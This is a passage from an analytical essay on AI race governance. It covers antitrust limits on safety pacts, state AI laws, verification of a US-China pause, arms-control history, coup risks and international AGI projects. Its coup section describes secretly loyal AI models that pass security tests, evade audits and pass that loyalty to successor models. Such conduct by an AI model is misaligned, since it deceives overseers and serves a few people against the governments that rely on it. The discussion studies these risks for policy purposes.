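If companies are in a stag hunt, the most direct remedy is to let them agree on a slower pace. Competition law makes that risky, because an agreement between rivals to delay better products looks much like a cartel. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. In both cases, the authorities thought cooperation had slowed a technology that protected the public.

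AI companies that agree among themselves to limit training may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds, even if they sincerely fear a disaster. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

Congress could write an exemption for agreements about safety, with officials present to keep the companies from discussing prices or customers. Or it could order every company to wait, as Amodei proposes. An order is simpler because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement. It would also bind any company that would have refused to sign, and one such company can be enough to restart a race.

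### Whom the rules protect

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so they may welcome rules that keep challengers out. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* that conflicting state laws will hurt startups and weaken American competitiveness. Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator, also prefers a federal law, but says states had to act because the federal government hadn't. New York and Illinois have partly met Stokes's objection by letting companies comply through equivalent federal standards, if any exist.

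The revenue threshold is a stronger reply, since it exempts most startups from the most expensive duties. But a well-funded laboratory with no product could reach the frontier and owe the state little more than basic disclosures and incident reports. New York's penalties apply only to large developers, so the laboratory could not be fined under them for failing to report. A threshold based on computing power alone would match the danger better, though it would place some burden on small companies.

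Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate. Uuk describes an open letter criticizing the EU for basing its most demanding duties on what companies declare about themselves, and calling for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. A regulator that depends on companies for information is easier to mislead, whatever its intentions. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new office, which gives the office a steady income but also means its money comes from those companies. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King notes that the state's regulator received less power than the law's sponsors had hoped.

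Having several regulators makes capture somewhat harder, because a company would have to win over officials in the EU, New York and Illinois. Whistleblowing measures also help. The EU has set up a channel for whistleblowers, and Illinois will protect employees who raise concerns. Companies might still influence a regulator, but the alternative is often that they regulate themselves.

### Whether a common rule makes the leader matter less

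None of the state laws sets a minimum level of safety for every company. The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests how much difference such a minimum could make. If every team must keep its safety level at m or above, the second team can't overtake the leader by going below m. The leader can then stay in front at any safety level up to m + D, where D is its lead. The table assumes a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4.

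| Required minimum | Safety of a careful leader | Safety of a leader that does only the minimum | Difference in the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 50 points |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 20 points |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 points |

The careful leader already meets a minimum safety level of 0.5, but the rule still raises its safety to 0.7 because its rival can no longer go below 0.5. The rule also protects the public from a careless leader, so it matters less which company is ahead, though the leader's character still makes some difference. This is good evidence for the structure claim where the danger is an accident or a loss of control, but it has little bearing on what a company would do after winning safely.

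The result depends on a minimum that inspectors can measure and enforce. The state laws instead let each company write its own framework and, in effect, choose its own minimum. These laws may make companies more honest about their differences without reducing those differences much.

The result also changes if there is a foreign rival the law can't reach. With the same numbers, a government can require its leading company to maintain a safety level of up to 0.5, and the company can still win the race. If the government requires 0.7, the foreign rival can win with a level just under 0.5. The chance of disaster is then about 50%, as it was without the rule, but the other country wins. This is the best argument against strict domestic rules, and it is strongest when the lead is small and the rival's enmity is high.

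That argument is much weaker against the American laws passed so far, which require documents, reports and audits and should slow training very little. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for research would cause a longer delay. It would take up a quarter to a half of a six-to-eight-month lead, and possibly more if it applied to one model after another. Chinese companies would lose some time too, since they learn from American models. American and European laws can also reach foreign companies that offer their models in those markets, but they give no one the right to inspect a Chinese government project.

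## Agreements between the United States and China and how to check them

Only an agreement between the United States and China could put inspectors inside both governments' AI projects. If such an agreement would hold only between governments that trusted each other, its success would depend on who the parties were, and the identity claim would be right about the hardest part of the problem. The better an agreement works between rivals who each expect the other to cheat if possible, the more it supports the structure claim.

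An agreement can work without trust only if each side can detect cheating early enough to respond, and if the response would leave the cheater worse off than complying would have. How hard this is depends on what the agreement limits.

### What an agreement could limit

| Limit | How inspectors could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Audit declared data centres and review the code for each run | A country may have data centres it hasn't declared |
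| Total compute | Count chips and monitor the few factories that make advanced ones | A country may hide chips before the count begins |
| Research into better methods | Interview researchers, review code and station auditors in companies | Much of this research needs few chips |
| Military uses | Compare each side's statements with what its forces visibly do | A weapon looks the same whether a person or a program decides to fire it |

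Most proposals start with compute, because data centres and chips are the only ingredients of AI that take up much space. But limiting compute alone wouldn't stop progress, since developers also improve their methods and data. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) therefore asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of research. He lists 28 possible measures, some of which are far from ready. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has helped draft an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

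The measures for known companies resemble those in other dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an international body could do the same at large AI developers. Companies could also register their research plans in advance, keep records for inspectors, and have several employees from different divisions sign statements that no forbidden work is going on. The statements would cost little, but a determined cheat could easily evade them.

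Inspectors who read a company's code might also learn how to copy its best work. Scher suggests letting an AI system read the code and report only whether the code breaks the rules. That would protect secrets, but the inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it wasn't itself trying to undermine the agreement.

It would also help for inspectors to review the methods used in every large training run. A country might invent a better method in a small secret laboratory, but it would probably want to use its largest data centres to take full advantage of that method. If inspectors monitored those data centres, they could notice an undeclared method. This wouldn't catch a country that also had a large secret data centre.

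A promise about military use is much harder to check. A drone's owner could replace its software the day after inspectors read it. Even an honest government might disagree with its rival about what counts as human control, since an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is only formally involved in each decision.

### Finding a secret project

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He cites a study of the methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have worked out about half of the innovations with fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Eight chips are roughly 1% of what the new American export rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

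But small experiments are not enough to reach the frontier, because many methods that work on a small scale fail on a large one. A secret project would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find. It would also need people with rare skills. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter, which is few enough for governments to keep track of most of them.

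He therefore expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. Governments could offer informants money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also search suspicious sites at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand such a search anywhere in another member's territory, although none has ever done so.

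Both methods have a serious weakness when the suspect is a government. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would run a far greater risk than an American who did the same. The same rules would therefore probably reveal more about the United States than about China. This supports the identity claim, because how well an agreement can work depends partly on what kind of state is being inspected.

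Secret projects will also become harder to detect if AI systems come to do most of the research. Such a project now needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it, but it would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Governments that want an agreement they can check have good reason to reach one before that happens.

### How growing compute shortens the warning

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could keep up a pause before cheating became too fast to respond to. In the main example, both countries stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research. One country is six months behind the other, which is close to China's position in mid-2026.

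The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If the follower's own research has a constant speed and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start, the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

times its original lag. That comes to twice the lag when u is about 3.9. Gan's main example also allows research to speed up, and sets the catch-up time at 12 months. If the follower cheats on the first day of the pause, the leader therefore has up to a year to notice and restart.

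But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In the example, their compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. If both countries comply for two years, the leader's advantage stays the same, but a follower that then starts cheating could catch up in 5.7 months.

To see when this ruins the agreement, suppose that each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, but only 1 if inspectors catch it in time, because the rival then restarts. Inspectors find cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and a country has w months in which to respond. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of escaping detection is small enough:

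e^(−mw) ≤ (2.5 − 1)/(3.2 − 1) = 0.68.

That requires mw to be at least 0.383, so inspectors need only about a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. But as w shrinks, m has to rise, which makes monitoring more expensive. Compliance is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27m, which limits m to about 0.056. The countries then need at least 6.9 months to respond.

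| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Monitoring cost as a share of what the pause is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 67% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 120% |

The cost passes 100% after 18.9 months, at which point both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The date varies considerably with the assumptions.

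| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The rival needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

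Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The example also counts a country as beaten once its rival passes it during the pause. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after it restarts. If only the final result mattered, such cheating would be much less tempting.

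The conclusion that warning time shrinks is sounder than the dates, since it follows from letting chips accumulate while capabilities stay fixed. A freeze on new chips would stop warning time from shrinking, and slower growth in the number of chips would delay the loss. Scher notes that only a handful of companies make cutting-edge chips, so inspectors could monitor new production more easily than research. But a freeze would be expensive because developers also need chips to serve their customers.

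### How much the agreement still depends on the rival

Gan's agreement doesn't require either country to trust the other's word, which is good support for the claim that the greatest risk lies in how the competition is structured. But each country must still judge what the other wants. If successful cheating were worth more than about 3.9 to one of them, instead of 3.2, and all the other numbers stayed the same, the agreement could not hold even on the first day. A state that is greedy in Glaser's sense is therefore harder to deter than a frightened one, and inspections don't reveal which kind a rival is.

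A 32% chance of detection also leaves a 68% chance that cheating succeeds. That doesn't matter if the rival calculates as the model assumes, but few governments would stake their survival on that assumption. Cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10% would require six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause and would cost each country about 5.2. Since the pause is worth only 1.5, the cost of monitoring would have to fall by more than two-thirds before they would pay for that much certainty.

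The danger of a race also affects whether an agreement to pause holds. In Gan's simulation, an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold from about the sixth month to the tenth. If a race instead carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

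A bigger American lead could help or hurt an agreement with China. Chip controls that slowed the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and security measures that halved diffusion would lengthen it to 14.9. Either would give inspectors more time to work. But if the leader expected to end up with 55% of the power after an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only 10.8 months. So the policies that people favour because they distrust China could make an agreement easier to check, provided that they leave Beijing enough reason to sign.

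### A plan for a five-year pause

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for such an agreement. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would happen in audited facilities. Research would be open for others to see.

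The six years between the agreement and the pause are a strength of the plan, because many of the methods of checking don't exist yet. Whistleblower channels and interviews could start quickly, but checking what a chip is doing needs much more research. The delay is also a risk, because if AI systems were doing most AI research by 2035, inspectors would be looking for secret projects that needed hardly any staff.

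Five years is also a long time compared with Gan's example, where even cheap monitoring supports an agreement for less than three years. Larsen and colleagues' pause could last longer than that only under better conditions, such as slower growth in compute, much cheaper monitoring or a requirement for both countries to do the same safety research. Gan suggests the agreement could also require inspectors to work faster each year, since a check that takes ten months would be adequate at first but useless later.

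The benefits of a pause depend heavily on what happens afterward. In Gan's simulation, a two-year pause with safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's AI. If it can't, and the follower carries on with weaker safety, the risk is still 79%. An agreement that ended with the pause might therefore achieve very little. Sharing safety research, as Rendall and colleagues recommend, would help in both cases.

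### Neither trust nor verification

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that there is neither trust nor verification with China. If he is right about verification, the United States would be foolish to slow down in return for a Chinese promise. The lack of trust alone is a weak argument against an agreement, since countries that trusted each other would have little need for inspectors. The nuclear and biological weapons agreements of the last century show what rivals that distrusted each other were able to achieve.

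In June 1946 the United States, which still had the only atomic bombs, offered to give them up once a system of international control was in place. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that a single authority should control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and discuss controls afterwards, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later.

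Neither government wanted to go first. Going first would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs, or the United States to disarm before it knew whether the inspections worked. Stalin may have been determined to get a bomb whatever the terms, so a better plan might also have failed.

Beijing could raise a similar objection to a pause that froze American AI ahead of Chinese AI. Timing would be easier than it was with nuclear weapons, because both countries already have advanced models and could stop on the same day. But disarmament would be harder to verify, since nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a model, whereas the United States could have dismantled its few bombs in front of witnesses.

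The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best example in support of Sacks's view. It banned the development and production of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

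American officials had strong suspicions from 1980 but couldn't prove them. Even with so many employees, the programme went on for nearly two decades before defectors revealed how large it was, which should worry anyone who relies on intelligence alone to find a secret AI project. The comparison with AI is fairly close, because a biological laboratory can make vaccines or weapons with much of the same equipment, just as a data centre can serve customers or train a forbidden model. A large data centre is easier to spot than a laboratory because of the electricity it uses, but a small research project is not.

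The missile treaties went much better, although the two sides distrusted each other just as much when negotiations began. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, with inspectors from each country watching the other. Inspectors also lived beside one missile plant in each country to check what left it. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules. It also required exchanges of data and allowed short-notice visits to missile bases.

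These treaties are strong evidence that rivals can keep an agreement without trusting each other, but they also show why inspections have to continue. The inspections under the 1987 treaty ended in 2001, as planned. Russia later developed a missile that the United States said broke the treaty, and the Americans withdrew in 2019.

Structure alone doesn't explain these inspections, however. Soviet leaders refused inspections on their own territory for decades, and accepted them only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The inspection rules worked without trust once they existed, but it took an unusual leader to agree to them. If Xi Jinping or an American president were as opposed to foreign inspectors as earlier Soviet leaders were, even the best inspection methods would make no difference.

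AI also lacks some of the features that made missiles easy to control. Missiles are large, take years to build in quantity and can't be copied. A few hidden missiles would barely have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads, so inspectors didn't have to find every one. A single secret AI project might matter far more if AI brings a decisive advantage, as some expect. Inspecting an AI company may also harm it more than a visit to a missile base harms an army. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself make a country less secure.

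China's record partly supports Sacks. It has never accepted limits on its nuclear forces, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. The agreement had no inspections, and three years later American officials were accusing China of breaking it. But China has accepted regular international inspections of its chemical industry since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

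Sacks is right that neither side should put much confidence in an unverified promise to limit AI. But China already accepts verification for chemicals, and the Soviet Union accepted it for missiles, so he goes too far if he means that verification with China is impossible. Nobody has yet shown that it can work for AI research. Counting chips and auditing large data centres look feasible, but finding small secret projects probably isn't. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore be a more sensible first agreement than a ban on research.

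### What the two governments have agreed

By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents, but they had not agreed to limit the development of AI.

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI. Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition.

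Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry later said that the first session had taken place during trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

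Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced the only AI commitments that year for which each government published its own text. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) contains the Chinese text, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the American one. The two texts match on the main points, but officials on each side have made further claims.

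| Subject | What both governments published | What one side has claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | They will discuss risks and benefits, and meet next by November (US text) or in November (Chinese text) | US: they will exchange ways of testing advanced models before release |
| Incidents | They will set up a communication channel | US: each side will alert the other directly to serious incidents |
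| Name of the technology | Nothing in common: the US text has "super intelligence" and the Chinese text has "AI" | US: both sides agreed to use "super intelligence". China: it respects the American wording |
| Military decisions | In 2024, that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | US: in November 2026, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The dispute over the name is minor, but it is a reason to be careful with one side's account of a meeting. The White House reported an agreement on the term, while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

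The same caution applies to the most important claim from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). His account is plausible, because Xi had said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control (*US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, CNA). But it is one government's description of a conversation, and Xi's general remark doesn't confirm a specific commitment.

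Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering major military operations. The broader version would include an air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles faster than a person can react, while the narrower one might exclude almost every weapon. He described no way of checking either version, so for now the understanding rests entirely on trust. It might still help commanders in both countries argue against automating the most dangerous decisions.

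### The incident channel and the next meetings

A channel for communicating about AI incidents requires less trust than a limit on AI. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, both governments would want to know quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Neither would have to reveal how its best models work. According to Xinhua, the two militaries have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing crises, which could be useful for the same reason.

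The channel still lacks most of what it would need to work. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. As of mid-November, there was no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an obvious reason for one government to alert the other would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make companies report such incidents. The United States has no federal law that does this, and New York's law defines them narrowly, so Washington could fail to warn Beijing of an incident because it didn't know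 about it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on cases of serious physical or economic harm, which would be easier to agree on but would leave out many early warnings.

A government could also use the channel dishonestly by blaming a deliberate attack on an AI system that had gone wrong. The other side would need evidence before believing such a message, and providing that evidence might expose secrets. The channel works without trust only if the other side can check the facts in an alert, so technical staff would probably be more useful than a telephone between leaders.

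Neither government has said whether the dialogue round due in November took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to Reuters, his remarks after the meeting were about military decisions, chips and trade. Officials may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without calling it a session of the dialogue.

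Trump has given little sign that he wants to go further. After the September summit he said the United States was ahead by at least a year and was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His estimate is well above the six to eight months that CAISI measured. If he believes the lead is that long, he has less reason to want a pause, and any agreement with inspections would require both countries to open their data centres. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, suspects that the September summit achieved close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. He thinks China is close enough to believe it can still catch up.

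Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the main unfinished business is trade, including a set of tariff cuts and the future of a truce that expires in January. On AI, agreeing on a list of reportable incidents and naming the officials who would receive the alerts would be a modest result, but more useful than another statement of principle.

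## Who holds power and who gains after a race

Even if the United States and China agree to slow down, one of them could still end up far ahead of everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that a state with a decisive advantage could become the authority above governments that Waltz said the international system lacks. People who want a democracy to gain that advantage first usually assume that it would still be a democracy years later.

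### Taking power with few helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) question that assumption in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now, anyone who tried has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but many of them held back, and legislators voted the decree down within hours. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems might never face such a refusal.

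A president or general could gradually replace people with AI systems that obey him alone, until he no longer needed anyone's consent. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want governments to set rules in advance on what they may use AI for, and developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

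The head of an AI company could act less openly by building systems that are secretly loyal to him. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. A secretly loyal model might also pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look for hidden loyalties, but no known test is sure to find them.

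A few insiders might need neither method if they alone had the best AI. They could use it to plan strategy, persuade voters, break into computers and design weapons, steadily gaining power until a coup was easy. The proposed remedy is for developers to share their most capable systems with several institutions.

All this requires AI that is more capable than today's and does what the plotters want. A coup that relied on agents as unreliable as GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved, could easily go wrong. But safety researchers are trying to remove this obstacle. Making AI more obedient lowers the risk of losing control of it, but also raises the risk that a few people will use it to take over, unless the AI refuses illegal orders.

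Governments would also have to act early, because a president who already commands an obedient AI army can ignore a rule against building one. The officials and executives who have to adopt the rules would also have to follow them, so they are more likely to accept limits before they know who will be in charge when the technology arrives.

### What a democratic lead depends on

The case for a democratic lead assumes that democracy is a lasting trait of a country. If Davidson and colleagues are right, democracy depends on institutions that AI could weaken. In a contest between the United States and China, American courts are part of what distinguishes one competitor from the other. Once the United States had won, the contest that mattered would be among people and companies inside the country, and the courts would be part of how that contest was structured. The claim that the greatest risk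 lies in who leads is therefore partly a claim about structure.

Those who think the greatest risk lies in who leads can fairly argue that working institutions are what make one leader better than another. China's leaders would not need to stage a coup to use AI without restraint from courts or newspapers, so a democracy starts with safeguards that China lacks.

The value of that head start depends on how long the institutions last. Suppose a democracy with a decisive advantage has a 1% chance each year of losing the institutions that restrain its leaders. Its chance of losing them within 20 years is then 18%. If AI raises the yearly chance to 5%, the 20-year chance is 64%. Suppose also that an autocracy with the same advantage is certain to rule without restraint. A democratic victory then lowers the risk of unrestrained rule by 36 percentage points if the yearly chance is 5%, and by 82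 points if good safeguards keep it at 1%. The safeguards therefore lower the risk by 46 points, but only if the democracy wins.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the two claims depend on each other here. Someone who wants a democracy to lead has more reason than anyone to want strong limits on what its leaders can do with AI. An American government that resisted such limits would weaken the case for an American lead.

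### One project or several

Keeping several developers at the frontier would make it harder for a few people to control the best AI, but it would also pressure those developers to race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether Western countries should merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Other writers want several countries to run one project together.

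| Arrangement | Pressure to race | Who controls the best AI |
|---|---|---|
| Several Western companies | Strongest, though regulation can reduce it | Several groups that can expose and resist one another |
| One national project | Little at home; could rise or fall with China | One group, closely tied to one government |
| One project run by several countries | Little among members; could rise or fall with outsiders | One group, but several governments can block some of its decisions |

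A merger would remove most of the rivalry between Western companies, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. It would also remove some useful competition, in which companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and try to sell more reliable products.

The effect on China is harder to predict. By pooling their chips, Western developers might get further ahead and have more time for caution. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment. A single project would have fewer systems to guard against theft and more money to guard them, but it would attract more serious attacks.

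Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. The merged project would have no Western competitor with the skill to notice a hidden loyalty or other wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell its best systems. A government could require it to let other companies adapt and sell its models, but a later government could drop the requirement.

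More projects also mean more people who might try to seize power. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of having a leader who would try and would succeed if nobody interfered. The chance of at least one such leader is 5% with one project and about 23% with five. Five projects are therefore safer than one only if rivals and officials would stop about four attempts in five. That seems achievable when the person seizing power runs a company, since the other companies would have comparable AI and strong reason to resist. It is much less certain when that person is the president, because all American companies answer to the same government.

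### A laboratory with several owners

An international project could restrain a president as well as a company. Proposals go back at least to *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which suggested a joint body to develop AGI. Some writers call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says such a project would probably face fewer doubts about its legitimacy than a corporate or national one, especially if its members are democratically accountable and come from every region. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues more skeptically that a joint developer would need technology powerful enough to matter to international stability, and would then have to keep dangerous systems from spreading.

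Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out how votes and shares would be divided in a project modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would own 52%. The other founding members would own 15% between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and some countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

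Votes would be allocated according to shares, though companies that bought shares couldn't vote. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI or whether to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding countries. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of at least five others. The leaders of every founding country could also shut down the project's data centres, and each would hold part of an encrypted model that nobody could unlock without two thirds of them.

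Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, since each member would fear the others and insist on checks. This is a good argument for sharing control before the project succeeds, but the checks might not hold afterwards. Half of the data centres would be in the United States. If an American president seized them, the shutdown switches would not help if his engineers had already disabled them.

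The plan also does little to reassure a rival like China. It would have an American majority, fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and cut off AI trade with countries that kept training their own frontier models. China could apply to join, but not as a founder. Beijing might see the project as an American bid for dominance backed by more countries.

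Intelsat's history offers some hope that the terms could improve. It began under interim arrangements, and permanent ones took effect in 1973 after four years of negotiation, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The AGI treaty would likewise be renegotiated within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. But satellites never made the United States powerful enough to do without its partners, and if AGI did, the renegotiation would be very one-sided.

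### What fairness could require

Most of the world's people live in countries that have no chance of leading in AI. Kumari reports that the United States has 74% of the world's compute and warns that other countries may have to live with systems shaped by decisions they didn't make. Those countries could reasonably ask for a share of the benefits, a say in the decisions, and protection from risks they didn't choose.

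A country can get one of these without the others. Forethought, for example, sets aside shares for countries that hold back, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, Nigeria, with about 3% of the world's people, would receive less than 0.2% of the project. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so Nigeria would get income but no seat unless it bought more. The founders would together hold 67% of the shares, just enough to outvote everyone else even on major decisions. Forethought admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international limit on American control.

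### Promising the prize away

A windfall clause is a company's binding promise to give away part of its profits if AI makes them extraordinarily large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that it might apply to yearly profits of at least 1% of the world's economic output, or more than $1 trillion today. They proposed it mainly for fairness, since the money could support people who had lost their jobs to AI, including those in poor countries whom an American tax would be unlikely to help. They also argue that American company law allows such a promise because a windfall is unlikely, so the expected cost is small.

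Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that the clause could also make a race safer. They added it to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety is its lead, D, divided by enmity, e. Let t be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let w be how much worse a company thinks it is for the money to go to the agreed causes than to itself, on the same scale as enmity. The clause makes losing less bad, because part of the prize goes to something the loser values too. In effect, it reduces enmity to

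e(1 − t)/(1 − tw).

The table uses a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.4 and a w of 0.2, so the companies prefer the agreed causes to a rival's victory.

| Share given away | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Second company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 56% | 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

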